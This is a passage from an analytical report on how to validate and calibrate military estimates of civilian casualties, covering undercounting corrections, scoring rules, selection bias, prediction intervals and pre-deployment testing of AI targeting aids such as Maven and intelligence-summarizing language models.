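The assumptions behind this calculation often fail. Both lists have to cover the same area and period. They also have to be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the committee copied some names from the hospital and the overlap is 40, the estimate falls to 75. Someone also has to match the names correctly. If different spellings hide ten of the 30 matches, the estimate rises to 150. Finally, everyone who died must have roughly the same chance of appearing on a given list. Families still under a collapsed building have almost no chance of appearing on either, so the method tends to miss them too.

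With three or more lists, researchers can check for some of these problems. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared hospital records from Gaza, an online survey by the health ministry and obituaries on social media. They estimated about 64,000 deaths from injuries by June 30, 2024. The ministry's count at the time was about 38,000, or about 59% of that estimate. Both totals include fighters.

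A validator couldn't simply put the published totals for Yemen into the formula. The Yemen Data Project and Airwars both draw on local media and social media, so their lists are unlikely to be independent, and the similarity of 224 and 238 is weaker evidence than it looks. The Pentagon's published report gives no names to match.

### Correcting the score

Take 500 strikes for which analysts predicted 20 civilian deaths in total. The official record shows 18. The estimates look accurate, and even slightly cautious. But if the detection rate is 40%, the number of people who died is about:

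> 18 ÷ 0.40 = 45

The analysts predicted 20 deaths, and the record lists 18. The prediction would have been right only if the record had captured 90% of the deaths. The exact capture rate is rarely known, so it makes sense to try several. At 60%, about 30 people died, and at 30%, about 60 did. The prediction is too low in both cases, though by how much is uncertain, and chance adds more uncertainty to a count as small as 18.

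Using a single rate for all 500 strikes can also hide where the error is. Suppose 12 of the recorded deaths were outdoors, where the record captures 80% of deaths, and six were inside buildings, where it captures 20%. The corrected figures are 15 deaths outdoors and 30 in buildings, which again makes 45. If the analysts had predicted ten deaths in each setting, their larger error was in buildings. But a validator who applied the average rate of 40% to both groups would get 30 deaths outdoors and 15 in buildings, and the analysts would then try to fix the wrong part of the method.

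The correction assumes that all 18 people recorded as dead were civilians killed by these strikes. If two of them were fighters, or died in someone else's attack, the calculation should start from 16, which gives an estimate of 40.

A drop in the detection rate can also make new software look good. Suppose that in the year before a military introduces an AI tool, it records 30 civilian deaths, which is 60% of the 50 that occurred. The next year it has the tool but fewer investigators, and it records 20 deaths, or 40% of the total. Recorded deaths have fallen by a third, but the actual number is still 50. US forces have been expanding their use of AI while cutting the staff who assess harm, so anyone who credits the software with a fall in recorded deaths should first check whether the detection rate has changed.

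### Who counts as a civilian

Counting civilian deaths requires deciding whether each person killed was a civilian. The Department of War excludes members of the civilian population who lost their protection by engaging in hostilities. Airwars uses nearly the same definition, counting people who took no active part in the fighting. The two would agree about most victims if the facts were known, but their counts can still differ widely because, for many of the dead, nobody knows whether they took part in the fighting.

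Suppose strikes kill 100 people. Good evidence identifies 30 as civilians and 20 as fighters, but the status of the other 50 is unknown. Analysts had predicted 40 civilian deaths. If assessors count the unknown people as fighters, they record 30 civilian deaths and the forecast looks cautious. If they count them as civilians, they record 80, twice the forecast. Only the counting rule differs, so a validator should report both the range from 30 to 80 and the rule the assessors used.

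The rule for classifying unidentified people should also be the same before and after the strike. If planners presume that unidentified people are civilians but assessors drop that presumption for the dead, the forecasts will include people who are missing from the record, and the estimates will seem to overstate the risk to civilians.

The largest recent example is the US campaign of strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept. The Pentagon's count of 153 civilians killed that year includes none of them, as both The Intercept and CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) note. US Southern Command found no civilian casualties that more likely than not resulted from its operations. The administration calls the dead narcoterrorists. The Intercept describes them as civilians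 and says the administration has offered no evidence for its claim. It also reports that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. If all of the dead were civilians, the Pentagon's total would rise from 153 to more than 273. Almost all of that difference depends on whether they were civilians, since neither side disputes that they died.

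A default probably misclassifies men and older boys most often. US Africa Command had acknowledged that a 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied information, it reviewed the video with new methods, conducted more interviews and added a third civilian, a teenage male. The department doesn't explain why earlier assessments left him out.

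A validator can look for this pattern by comparing the recorded victims with the usual residents of such places. If adult men make up a quarter of the residents of a row of apartment houses, but the record lists 75 women and children and no men among the civilian dead, assessors have probably classified some civilian men as fighters.

Misidentification causes a more serious problem. If software wrongly labels a man a militant before the strike and assessors take his status from the same file, they will record him as a militant and count the mistake as a success. To avoid this, assessors need evidence that the targeting staff didn't use, such as employment records or interviews with people who knew him. Ideally, they should decide his status before they see the label.

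### When there are too many strikes to investigate

The Pentagon's 2022 action plan calls for it to be ready to limit and respond to civilian harm in any operating environment (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, 2024). In Iran it is far from meeting that goal. In May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators that he had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026) reports that for the first 24 days of the war alone, human rights activists had recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths and Airwars at least 130 separate incidents. It describes the death counts as verified minimums. Outside groups also have trouble keeping up. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns*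 points out that documentation fragments when one violent episode closely follows another, as happened in Iran in 2025 and 2026.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, to study how to assess harm in large wars. The institute's researchers interviewed more than 25 experts, reviewed earlier work and examined case studies. They concluded that such wars may need assessments of harm across a whole area or operation, instead of the separate inquiries common in counterterrorism. According to the Department of War's summary, commanders would choose a method based on how freely investigators can move, how fast and violent the fighting is, and what data exist. The researchers also recommended feeding the results back into planning and targeting, working with allies and aid groups to collect data, and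 using AI to analyze it.

When there are thousands of strikes, assessing whole areas is probably the only way to get a reasonable total. But a total is less useful for validation because it can't be matched to individual estimates. If 400 civilians died in a city where analysts had predicted 150, the estimates were too low overall, but nobody can tell from the total whether the density tables, the surveillance or the identification of targets was at fault.

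A military could combine the two approaches by estimating the total for the area and also investigating a random sample of strikes in depth. If there were 5,000 strikes, investigating a sample of 200 would take 4% of the work of investigating them all. The sample would give a detection rate to apply to the rest and show which kinds of estimate fail. Staff would have to draw it before complaints arrive, because otherwise they will tend to pick strikes that are already well known. They would also need to store each forecast with its outcome, which is harder now that the Pentagon has dropped its planned civilian harm database.

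AI could help sort thousands of videos and posts, match names across spellings and find reports of the same incident. The model that judged whether people were present before the strike shouldn't do this work, at least not from the same kind of video. If it can't detect a family inside a building before the strike, it probably won't detect them in the rubble afterwards, and both the forecast and the record will wrongly show that nobody was there.

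## Scoring predictions against outcomes

The US method for estimating collateral damage "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA. The article calls for a study that compares the estimates with outcomes and identifies the kinds of strike for which they are too low or too high. Commanders would benefit as well as civilians, because an estimate that is too high can delay or stop a strike over harm that would not have happened.

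### What has happened since 2018

A 2010 Joint Staff study had made the same proposal eight years earlier, asking the military to validate its estimation tools with real data. Lewis told Defense Daily in about January 2021 that very little had come of either request, or of a wider review of civilian casualties that Defense Secretary James Mattis had approved in 2018. He blamed this on the work having no dedicated money and no one in charge. By then the military required analysts to use a program called DCiDE for collateral damage analysis but had released nothing on how well it works. Asked about this, Lewis said that "we don't really have an answer".

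The Pentagon has since ordered something close to the missing study. The Department of Defense's policy on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), directs the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to lead efforts to "periodically review and improve" the method, together with the technical group that handles its weapon data. The order sets no interval for these reviews and doesn't mention outcomes. The military services must supply the group with data on explosive weight, fragments and accuracy. A review could use these data to improve forecasts of building damage without ever checking how many people were inside. The Pentagon's assurance to Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method is hard to judge for the same reason.

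In July 2024 the Joint Chiefs issued their own instruction, CJCSI 5840.01, with further guidance on the policy. The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found that the instruction sets no minimum standards for civilian harm assessments, such as questions every assessment should answer. If one command records how many victims were indoors and another doesn't, a validator can't combine their cases.

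The policy also requires commanders to archive data on their strikes, as far as practicable, and the Army to build a shared database of harm assessments. The database was due on October 1, 2025. According to DoD OIG, people who tested it found it unusable, and the Army then stopped paying for it. The department had also rejected a 2024 recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to set goals and measures for judging whether its civilian harm plan was working. The department is now reviewing the policy and expects to finish by the end of 2026, so the order for periodic reviews may change.

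No calibration study has appeared in public. A classified one may exist, but the database that would have made it much easier does not.

### Forecasts that a validator can score

A prediction can be scored only if staff recorded it before the strike and the outcome is measured in the same unit. Most US files contain no probability, only the word "low" or a single casualty estimate.

A validator can still score a rating such as "low" by counting how often strikes with that rating hurt civilians. If analysts rated 900 strikes low at level 4 and 27 of them hurt civilians, "low" has meant a 3% risk at that level. Commanders can then say whether that is the risk they thought they were accepting.

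Phrases about certainty need the same treatment. Before the Kabul strike, the military had "reasonable certainty" that it would harm no civilians. If such judgments turn out wrong 10% of the time, they are overconfident in a command where the phrase means 95% sure and too cautious in one where it means 80%. Under the 2023 policy, the Joint Chiefs must standardize these terms. DoD OIG found that they had done so only in doctrine, which is official advice and not an order, and had not defined how certain an officer must be to identify a target. The Joint Staff replied that its task had never included defining that level of certainty. A separate DoD OIG advisory from February 2026, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, makes two recommendations, but the final report is classified.

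Some strikes have no forecast. In Mosul al-Jadidah, according to Defense Daily, staff skipped even an informal estimate just before the attack because snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building. A study limited to strikes with estimates would leave out this strike, one of the deadliest errors of that war. It would be fairer to record it as a forecast of zero civilian deaths, since the officers acted as if they had made that forecast, and to report results with and without such cases.

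The record should also show which software contributed to each estimate. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes made with and without them.

### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

Suppose a system has given each of 1,000 strikes a probability of harming at least one civilian, and investigators have found out what happened. The validator groups the strikes by stated risk:

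| Stated risk | Strikes | Harmful strikes expected | Harmful strikes observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 41 | 47 | 1.1 |

Harm in the group that the system rated safest was two and a half times as common as stated, even though the total looks fine. If the 1% were right, the probability of 15 or more harmful strikes in 600 would be less than 1 in 500. The errors in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. The error in the first row is also the most dangerous kind, because commanders presumably look least closely at the strikes with the lowest stated risk.

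For numbers of deaths, the matching measure is the observed-to-expected ratio:

> Observed-to-expected ratio = deaths that occurred ÷ deaths predicted

A ratio of actual to predicted deaths above 1 means the forecasts were too low. In the earlier example of 500 strikes with 20 predicted deaths, the ratio is 0.9 if the validator uses the 18 deaths on record and 2.25 after correcting for unrecorded ones. For US casualty estimates, both the actual and predicted counts must include the injured.

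The ratio between predicted and actual deaths can be 1 even when every estimate is wrong. For example, analysts might predict two deaths in each of ten strikes. If nine of the strikes kill nobody and the tenth kills 20, the predicted and actual totals are both 20. Validators therefore need to calculate the ratio for separate groups of strikes as well as for all strikes together, and strikes on misidentified targets should be one of those groups.

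Morais Figueiredo and Lewis write in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2025) that air strikes typically don't account for civilians inside structures, and that forces often fail to detect people passing through the target area. Strikes on buildings and strikes near busy roads would therefore be sensible groups to test separately first. The validator should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because among 40 groups with perfectly good forecasts, about two will fail a test at the usual 5% level by luck.

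### Why rare harm defeats simple scores

The share of forecasts that were right is a poor single score for comparing two systems when civilian harm is rare. If 2% of strikes kill civilians, a program that always predicts "no harm" is right 98% of the time but misses every one of those strikes.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does better. For each strike, take the stated probability p, and let y be 1 if the strike killed a civilian and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences, and lower is better:

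> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, always forecasting zero scores 0 on the 98% of strikes that kill no civilians and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.0200. Always forecasting the correct 2% averages 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196. The 2% forecast scores better, but by so little that a few strikes that happen to kill no civilians could reverse the order.

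The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened:

> Logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better here too. A forecast of zero gives no probability to a death, and −ln(0) is infinite, so the first death rules out the program that always answers zero, however many harmless strikes came before. Several constant forecasts compare as follows when the true rate is 2%:

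| Constant forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.01996 | 0.139 |
| 1% | 0.01970 | 0.102 |
| 2% (correct) | 0.01960 | 0.098 |
| 4% | 0.02000 | 0.104 |

If the true risk is 2%, a forecast of 4% gets the same Brier score, on average, as a forecast of zero. It scores slightly worse than a forecast of 0.1%, which is one-twentieth of the true risk. On the logarithmic score, the 4% forecast does much better than the 0.1% one. A military that chooses software by Brier score alone could end up with a product that underestimates the risk by a factor of 20.

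A single bad record can determine the logarithmic score. If the software rounds 0.4% down to 0, or an investigator blames the wrong aircraft for a death, a good system can get an infinitely bad score. Validators should score the probability before rounding and check by hand the few strikes that contribute most to the total.

If 20 of 1,000 strikes kill civilians, a system that gives every strike a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated, but a commander can't use it to tell which strikes are more dangerous. Suppose a better system correctly gives 100 of the strikes an 11% risk and the other 900 a 1% risk. The 100 higher-risk strikes then include 11 of the 20 that kill civilians. This system's Brier score is 0.0187, about 5% better than the constant forecast's, and its logarithmic score is 0.085, about 13% better. Both scores therefore reward a system for distinguishing dangerous strikes from safer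 ones, as well as for calibration.

### How many strikes it takes

A contractor might report that its tool cleared 300 strikes and none of them harmed a civilian. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of 300 harmless strikes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but it can't distinguish 0.9% from zero. As a rule, when nothing has gone wrong in n strikes, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about:

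> 3 ÷ n

Supporting a claim that the risk is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 strikes without harm. If the random sample of 200 strikes from the previous section all proved harmless, it would support only a claim that the risk is below 1.5%. These limits assume that investigators notice all harm. If they notice only 40% of harmful strikes, 300 strikes with no recorded harm are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

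Telling two low rates apart takes many strikes. Suppose a system states a 2% risk for each strike and a validator wants to check whether the true risk is 4%. In 500 strikes, the validator would expect 10 harmful ones if the forecasts were right, and might raise the alarm at 16. This threshold gives a false alarm about 5% of the time if the risk is 2% and catches the error about 85% of the time if it is 4%. With rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, the same test needs around 5,000 strikes. The validator needs a separate sample of 500 or 5,000 strikes for each group they want to judge separately.

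The United States carried out far more strikes than that in Iran. What is scarce is outcomes that somebody has investigated.

### Deaths come in clusters

Most statistical formulas for counts assume that each death happens independently of the others. People in the same building often die together, so a count of deaths contains less information than it would if the deaths were independent.

Suppose analysts predicted a total of 60 deaths across 1,000 strikes, and 40 people died. If 40 strikes killed one person each, the 95% interval for the underlying number of deaths runs from about 29 to 54, so the forecast of 60 was probably too high. If four strikes killed ten people each, the validator has seen only four events. The interval for the number of such strikes then runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to 11 to 102 deaths, so a forecast of 60 or even 90 could easily be right.

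A quick way to allow for this is to square the deaths in each strike, add the squares and take the root:

> Standard error of total deaths ≈ √(sum of squared deaths per strike)

The standard error is 6.3 for 40 strikes that kill one person each, and 20 for four strikes that kill ten people each. The Pentagon counted 153 deaths in Yemen in 2025, from three strikes that killed 80, 68 and 5 people, which gives a standard error of about 105. Whatever analysts predicted for that campaign, one couldn't tell much from those deaths alone about whether the method was biased.

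Deaths in separate strikes can also share a cause. If the four deadly strikes all hit one district in the week after families fled there, they probably reflect a single mistake about where people were. The validator should then treat each district and week as one unit. A common technique called the bootstrap can estimate how much the ratio varies. It draws whole units at random, with repeats, and recalculates the ratio for each of thousands of such draws. With only a handful of deadly units, the resulting range will still tend to be too narrow.

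### Strikes that nobody carried out

Outcomes exist only for strikes that a commander approved, and approval depends partly on the estimate. Scoring predictions on only these strikes can make an estimation method look better or worse than it is.

If 200 proposed strikes would each cause 10 casualties, and the analysts' method is right on average but noisy, it might estimate 5 for half of them and 15 for the other half. A commander who approves only the strikes estimated at 5 has selected only underestimates. Those strikes cause 10 casualties each, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 2, even though the average estimate across all 200 proposals was correct.

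The strikes that went ahead really did hurt twice as many people as the commander had accepted. But doubling every estimate would be the wrong correction, because it would turn the estimates of 15 into estimates of 30.

The bias can also make the method appear to overestimate risk. If commanders reject strikes for reasons the estimate did not include, such as a pilot's doubts about a house, the approved strikes will be safer than estimated.

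One test is to have a second analyst re-estimate each approved strike without seeing the first estimate or the outcome. In the example, the second estimates would average 10, against 5 for the first, and the gap would reveal the selection. This works only to the extent that the two analysts make different mistakes, which they won't if both use the same outdated table.

Validators can avoid this problem by also checking the estimates for rejected strikes. Surveillance or later interviews can often show how many people were in the building at the planned time, even though nobody can observe how many the strike would have hurt. The validator compares that number with the presence estimate for both rejected and approved strikes. If the estimates ran too high for the rejected strikes and too low for the approved ones, selection explains at least part of the error. This test requires the military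 to keep its files on rejected strikes, which it otherwise has little reason to do.

### Estimates just under a cutoff

A cutoff value creates a temptation. If an estimate above 10 means waking a general, a planner with an estimate of 11 has a reason to look again at the inputs. Suppose the proposals in a campaign, including the rejected ones, look like this:

| Casualty estimate | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
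|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed strikes | 22 | 20 | 18 | 34 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

Based on the counts at neighboring values, one would expect about 16 estimates of exactly 10 and about 15 of 11. The actual counts are 18 higher than expected at 10 and 11 lower at 11. Economists use a formal version of this comparison, which Justin McCrary published in 2008, to detect people adjusting figures to stay on the right side of a rule. Rounding in the casualty formula also produces some spikes, so the validator should check that the spike at 10 moves when the cutoff does.

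A spike may mean that planners dishonestly lowered some estimates, or that they moved attacks to times when fewer people were around, as a cutoff is supposed to encourage. Outcomes are unlikely to show which happened. If planners had lowered 18 estimates from 12 to 10, the 34 strikes would cause about 376 casualties instead of the predicted 340, a ratio of 1.1. Because deaths are so clustered, no validator could detect a difference that small.

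The file history is more useful. Changing the time of attack can make a real reduction in risk, but a lower population density with no new intelligence behind it is suspicious. The second analyst's blind estimates can also help. If they average 8 for strikes originally estimated at 8, but 12 for strikes originally estimated at 10, somebody has probably been lowering the original estimates. In this example, that hardly affects the accuracy of the method, but it kept 18 decisions from the higher commander who should have made them.

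### Correcting the estimates

If forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, the military can recalibrate them by adjusting each stated risk to match how often harm followed similar forecasts in the past. In the table of 1,000 strikes, a stated 1% would become 2.5%. The 5% and 20% groups would move less than their raw ratios suggest, because chance could explain the difference. For casualty counts, the adjustment is a multiplier for each type of strike.

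The validator must then test the new numbers on later strikes. Any correction will look good on the strikes that produced it.

Recalibration can't add information that the system lacks. If the software estimates a 1% risk for both an empty house and a house full of displaced relatives, recalibration will change both estimates to 2.5%, and the commander still can't tell the houses apart from the estimates.

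Scaling estimates by a multiplier can also make them worse when the record of harm is incomplete. In the example with 20 predicted deaths, 18 recorded and 45 actual, the right multiplier is 2.25. An analyst who trusted the record would use 0.9, which would lower estimates that were already less than half the actual toll. Just Security warned of this vicious cycle in 2018. If the military's counts after strikes are generally too low, its estimates before strikes presumably are too. Software that learns automatically from officially recorded outcomes would repeat the error with every update.

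### Giving a range

A prediction interval gives the range that the US worksheet leaves out, and it should contain the actual number of casualties a stated share of the time. If 100 investigated strikes had 90% intervals, about ten outcomes should fall outside them. If 20 do, the intervals are too narrow, because chance alone would put 20 or more outside in only about two of every thousand sets of 100 strikes.

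Conformal prediction is a way to build such ranges from past errors without assuming that the underlying model is any good. For an upper limit at 90%, it works like this:

1. Collect past strikes of a similar kind with well-investigated outcomes, for example 199 of them.
2. For each, subtract the estimate from the actual number of casualties.
3. Sort the 199 differences from smallest to largest and take the 180th, which is 90% of 199 plus one.
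4. Add it to the new estimate. If the 180th difference is 4 and the new estimate is 3, the upper limit is 7.

The new strike's casualties will be at or below the limit at least 90% of the time, provided the old and new strikes are interchangeable, as if the new one had been drawn at random from all of them.

When nearly all strikes harm nobody, the 180th difference may well be zero, and the upper limit then equals the estimate. A useful warning about rare disasters needs a level of 99% or 99.9%, which takes at least 99 or 999 past cases, respectively. With only that many cases, the limit is the estimate plus the worst past miss.

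The 90% is also an average over all strikes. With 300 warehouses and 100 apartment houses, the limits could hold for 97% of the warehouses and only 69% of the apartment houses and still reach 90% overall. The validator should calculate limits for each type of building separately, if there are enough cases.

### When conditions change

In war, new strikes often differ from the earlier strikes used to calibrate a model, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a model calibrated on strikes in a half-empty city may be used to estimate risk in a crowded one after the front moves.

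*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested image and text classifiers on increasingly altered data and found that calibration got worse as the alteration grew. Adjusting a model's confidence using the original data improved calibration on similar data, but not reliably on altered data. The study didn't test military systems, but nothing suggests that they would do better.

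If only the mix of strikes has changed, reweighting past cases is a fairly good remedy. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) shows how to give more weight to the cases that resemble the new ones. A force that used to hit mostly warehouses and now hits mostly apartment houses could count its old apartment cases more heavily. This works only if an apartment house of a given description holds about as many people as before. If families have taken in relatives, no weighting of old cases will account for the extra people.

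Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for setting prediction ranges under changing conditions in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The method widens the next range after an outcome falls outside the current one, and narrows it slightly after an outcome falls inside. Over a long run, the ranges contain close to the target share of outcomes, however conditions change.

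In weather or finance, the outcome is known the next day. An assessment of civilian harm can take months, so after a population moves, the ranges would still reflect where people used to live while strikes were killing them elsewhere. Unrecorded deaths also make the ranges less reliable, because a strike that wrongly appears harmless counts as a success and narrows the next range. The method could still work if investigators examined a random sample of strikes within days. Without such a sample, it is safer to treat the calibration as expired when the population moves, and to tell the commander so.

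### Which errors cost more

An estimate that is ten civilians too low can lead a commander to approve a strike that kills people nobody expected to be there, while one that is ten too high can lead to a delay or the loss of a lawful target. Most people would weigh these errors differently, but standard scores treat them alike. The choice of score can therefore change the result of validating estimates of civilian harm.

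Take a house with a 60% chance of being empty and a 40% chance of holding ten people, all of whom the strike would hurt. Three ways of scoring a forecast of the number of casualties give these average penalties:

| Forecast | Size of the error | Squared error | Error, with underestimates counted nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 60 | 6 |

Suppose a house has a 40% chance of containing a family of ten and is otherwise empty. Software trained to minimize the average size of its errors would do best by estimating zero civilians. If it were trained to minimize squared error, the best estimate would be 4, the true average. If underestimates counted nine times as heavily as overestimates, it would be 10, the 90th percentile. Anyone evaluating a developer's claim of low average error therefore first needs to know how the developer measured error.

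The nine is a moral and military judgment, so a commander or a government should set it, not the company that builds the software. It is also better kept out of the estimate. A commander who weighs expected harm against military advantage needs the average of 4, and can see the 40% chance of ten casualties beside it. If the software reports 10 to be safe, without disclosing the padding, commanders will eventually notice that most strikes cause far fewer casualties than estimated. They may then start to discount all the estimates, including those that nobody had padded.

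## Testing a system before it is used

A military can find many of a tool's errors before anyone relies on it in a strike. Testers give the tool cases to which they already know the answers, such as a house with ten volunteers inside, and count its mistakes. The order of the work matters, because people who have already seen the results, or already bought the software, will be tempted to adjust the standard to fit. A sound plan has five steps:

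1. Define what users may do with the tool.
2. Set the highest acceptable error rates.
3. Build the test cases.
4. Compare the tool with trained analysts on the same cases.
5. Approve the tool, narrow its use or reject it.

### The permitted use and the error limits

A permitted use such as "helps protect civilians" is too vague to test. A testable one might be: "The software marks people in the open in video taken by this camera, by day and in clear weather, over towns in this country." Night video would then need its own test.

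The permitted use should also specify what analysts may conclude from the output. A military could let them add people to an estimate when the software detects someone, but never remove people when it detects nobody. If the software missed a family of ten, the estimate would still include the number of occupants expected from the population density table.

The acceptable amount of error depends on the setting. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument that planners might tolerate software that can't tell ships apart in an area of sea that civilian vessels have had time to leave. Few people would accept a similar level of error in a city.

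Missed civilians and false alarms need separate limits. Suppose testers use 1,000 scenes, 400 with civilians and 600 without, and run the software at three sensitivities:

| Sensitivity | Civilian scenes missed | False alarms | Scenes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 of 400 (30%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 87% |
| Medium | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90% |
| High | 8 of 400 (2%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 75% |

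A buyer who looks only at the last column, the share of correct answers, will choose medium sensitivity and accept that the software misses 10% of the scenes with civilians. As with forecasts of rare harm, this share is even more misleading when few scenes contain civilians. The low setting would then look best, even though it would still miss 30% of the scenes with civilians.

A 2% limit on misses would require the high setting. But if the software raises an alarm for 40% of empty scenes, analysts will probably start to ignore it, so a limit on false alarms protects civilians too. If no setting meets both limits, the tool fails the test.

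Early reports about Maven show that a single accuracy figure can be confusing. A week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true. If a video shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 90 bushes, animals and shadows, it has found 80% of the people and vehicles, but 53% of its marks are wrong.

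### What the test cases must contain

Developers often test a model on a random sample of their own data, which has the same places, cameras and weather as the data they trained it on. A test for civilian risk should favor cases that are common in war but rare in the developers' data.

| Condition | Example of a test case | A passing result |
|---|---|---|
| People indoors or under cover | Ten volunteers stay inside a house during filming | "Unknown", never "empty" |
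| Children | Families with children of known ages cross a yard | Children missed no more often than the limit for adults |
| Displaced families | Records list four residents, but a recent report mentions 20 | The estimate rises well above four |
| A school or clinic absent from the database | Testers delete a real school from a copy of the map | A warning that the building's use is unconfirmed |
| Old imagery | The newest image predates a new wall and entrance | The age of the image appears beside the label |
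| Poor weather | The same street in clear air, dust, rain and snow | Stated uncertainty grows as the view gets worse |
| An unseen region | Developers keep one country out of the training data | The error limits hold there too |
| Deception | Someone carries a militant's phone into a family's home | One planted signal doesn't relabel the household |

Testers must check the tool's estimates against a source better than its own sensor. If they label a video only by watching it, they will mark a house as empty when the family inside is out of view, and then score the software as correct for missing them. They can avoid this error by using volunteers at a training site, site visits or residents' records.

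Testers should also combine conditions. On a cold, wet night, families are indoors and the video is poor, so a tool that handles each condition separately could fail when they occur together.

Past errors also make useful test cases. Testers could give software the 2013 and 2025 images of the Minab school and see whether it detects the fence. But vendors can read about famous strikes, and a model's training data may include them, so testers should use mostly unpublished cases and keep them from the vendor.

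### How much conditions changed Maven's results

Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven in early 2024. According to Nordot's account of them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software was closer to 60%, and only 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* also gives the 84% and 60%, but as test results for "objects", so the exact task is a little uncertain. There is no matching snow figure for soldiers, who presumably also do worse in snow.

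Unfamiliar surroundings probably explain much of the drop. According to Bateman and Manson, nobody had adapted the software to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Americans pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes a similar drop, from a 70% success rate in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground.

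The Project Maven team knew from the start that its algorithm would need refining in new locations. In IBTimes UK's *What is Project Maven?*, Shanahan, the general then in charge, said the first five days of a deployment were vital for this work because a new location could have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. During those days, a force uses software that nobody has tested there.

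A drop of this size matters for a presence estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 houses, 400 of them occupied, a drone detected people in 60% of the occupied houses, which left a 21% chance that a house with nobody detected was occupied. If the detection rate falls to 30% in a new region, 280 of the 880 houses with nobody detected are occupied, or 32%. A commander who still uses the old rate will underestimate the chance that people are inside.

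All of these percentages are old, or may describe old models, and today's software is very likely better. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research center, reports that performance has improved dramatically by all accounts. But its most striking figure is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This is little evidence of how often the software misses a family in a new location.

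### Comparing with analysts, then deciding

Analysts should judge the same cases as the software, with the same images and about as much time as they would have in an operation. If analysts get an hour per scene in the test but two minutes in a war, the software will look worse compared with them than it would in use.

Testers also need to record which cases the soldiers and the software each got wrong. Bloomberg's figures were 84% for soldiers and 60% for software. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 6% of tanks (0.16 × 0.40), so together they could find 94%. If the software finds only tanks that the soldiers also find, the two together still find 84%. A tool that scores lower than people can therefore be well worth having if it catches what they miss. Kraus recounts that in one early raid, Maven's algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human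 screeners had missed.

A tool might stay within both limits for people outdoors but miss 60% of the scenes with people indoors. A sensible decision would be to approve it for adding people seen outdoors to the civilian estimate, but forbid its use as evidence that a building is empty. The approval should name the software version, settings, sensors and region, and set an end date. Approval also requires enough test cases of each kind, which can mean thousands when errors are rare. If the tool exceeds a limit, the military can narrow its use or reject it, but raising the limit afterwards would make the test pointless.

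### Testing a language model

Testers can use invented documents to check a language model that summarizes intelligence. They might write 20 documents about a house, three of which mention the people who live there, and check how the model's summary handles those three.

To find fabricated sources, testers ask for the document behind every statement. A simple program can check whether the document exists, but a person has to check whether it supports the statement. A real document that doesn't support the statement is much easier to overlook than an invented one. Some folders should contain nothing about residents. For these, the correct answer is that there is no information, and testers count how often the model reports a household anyway.

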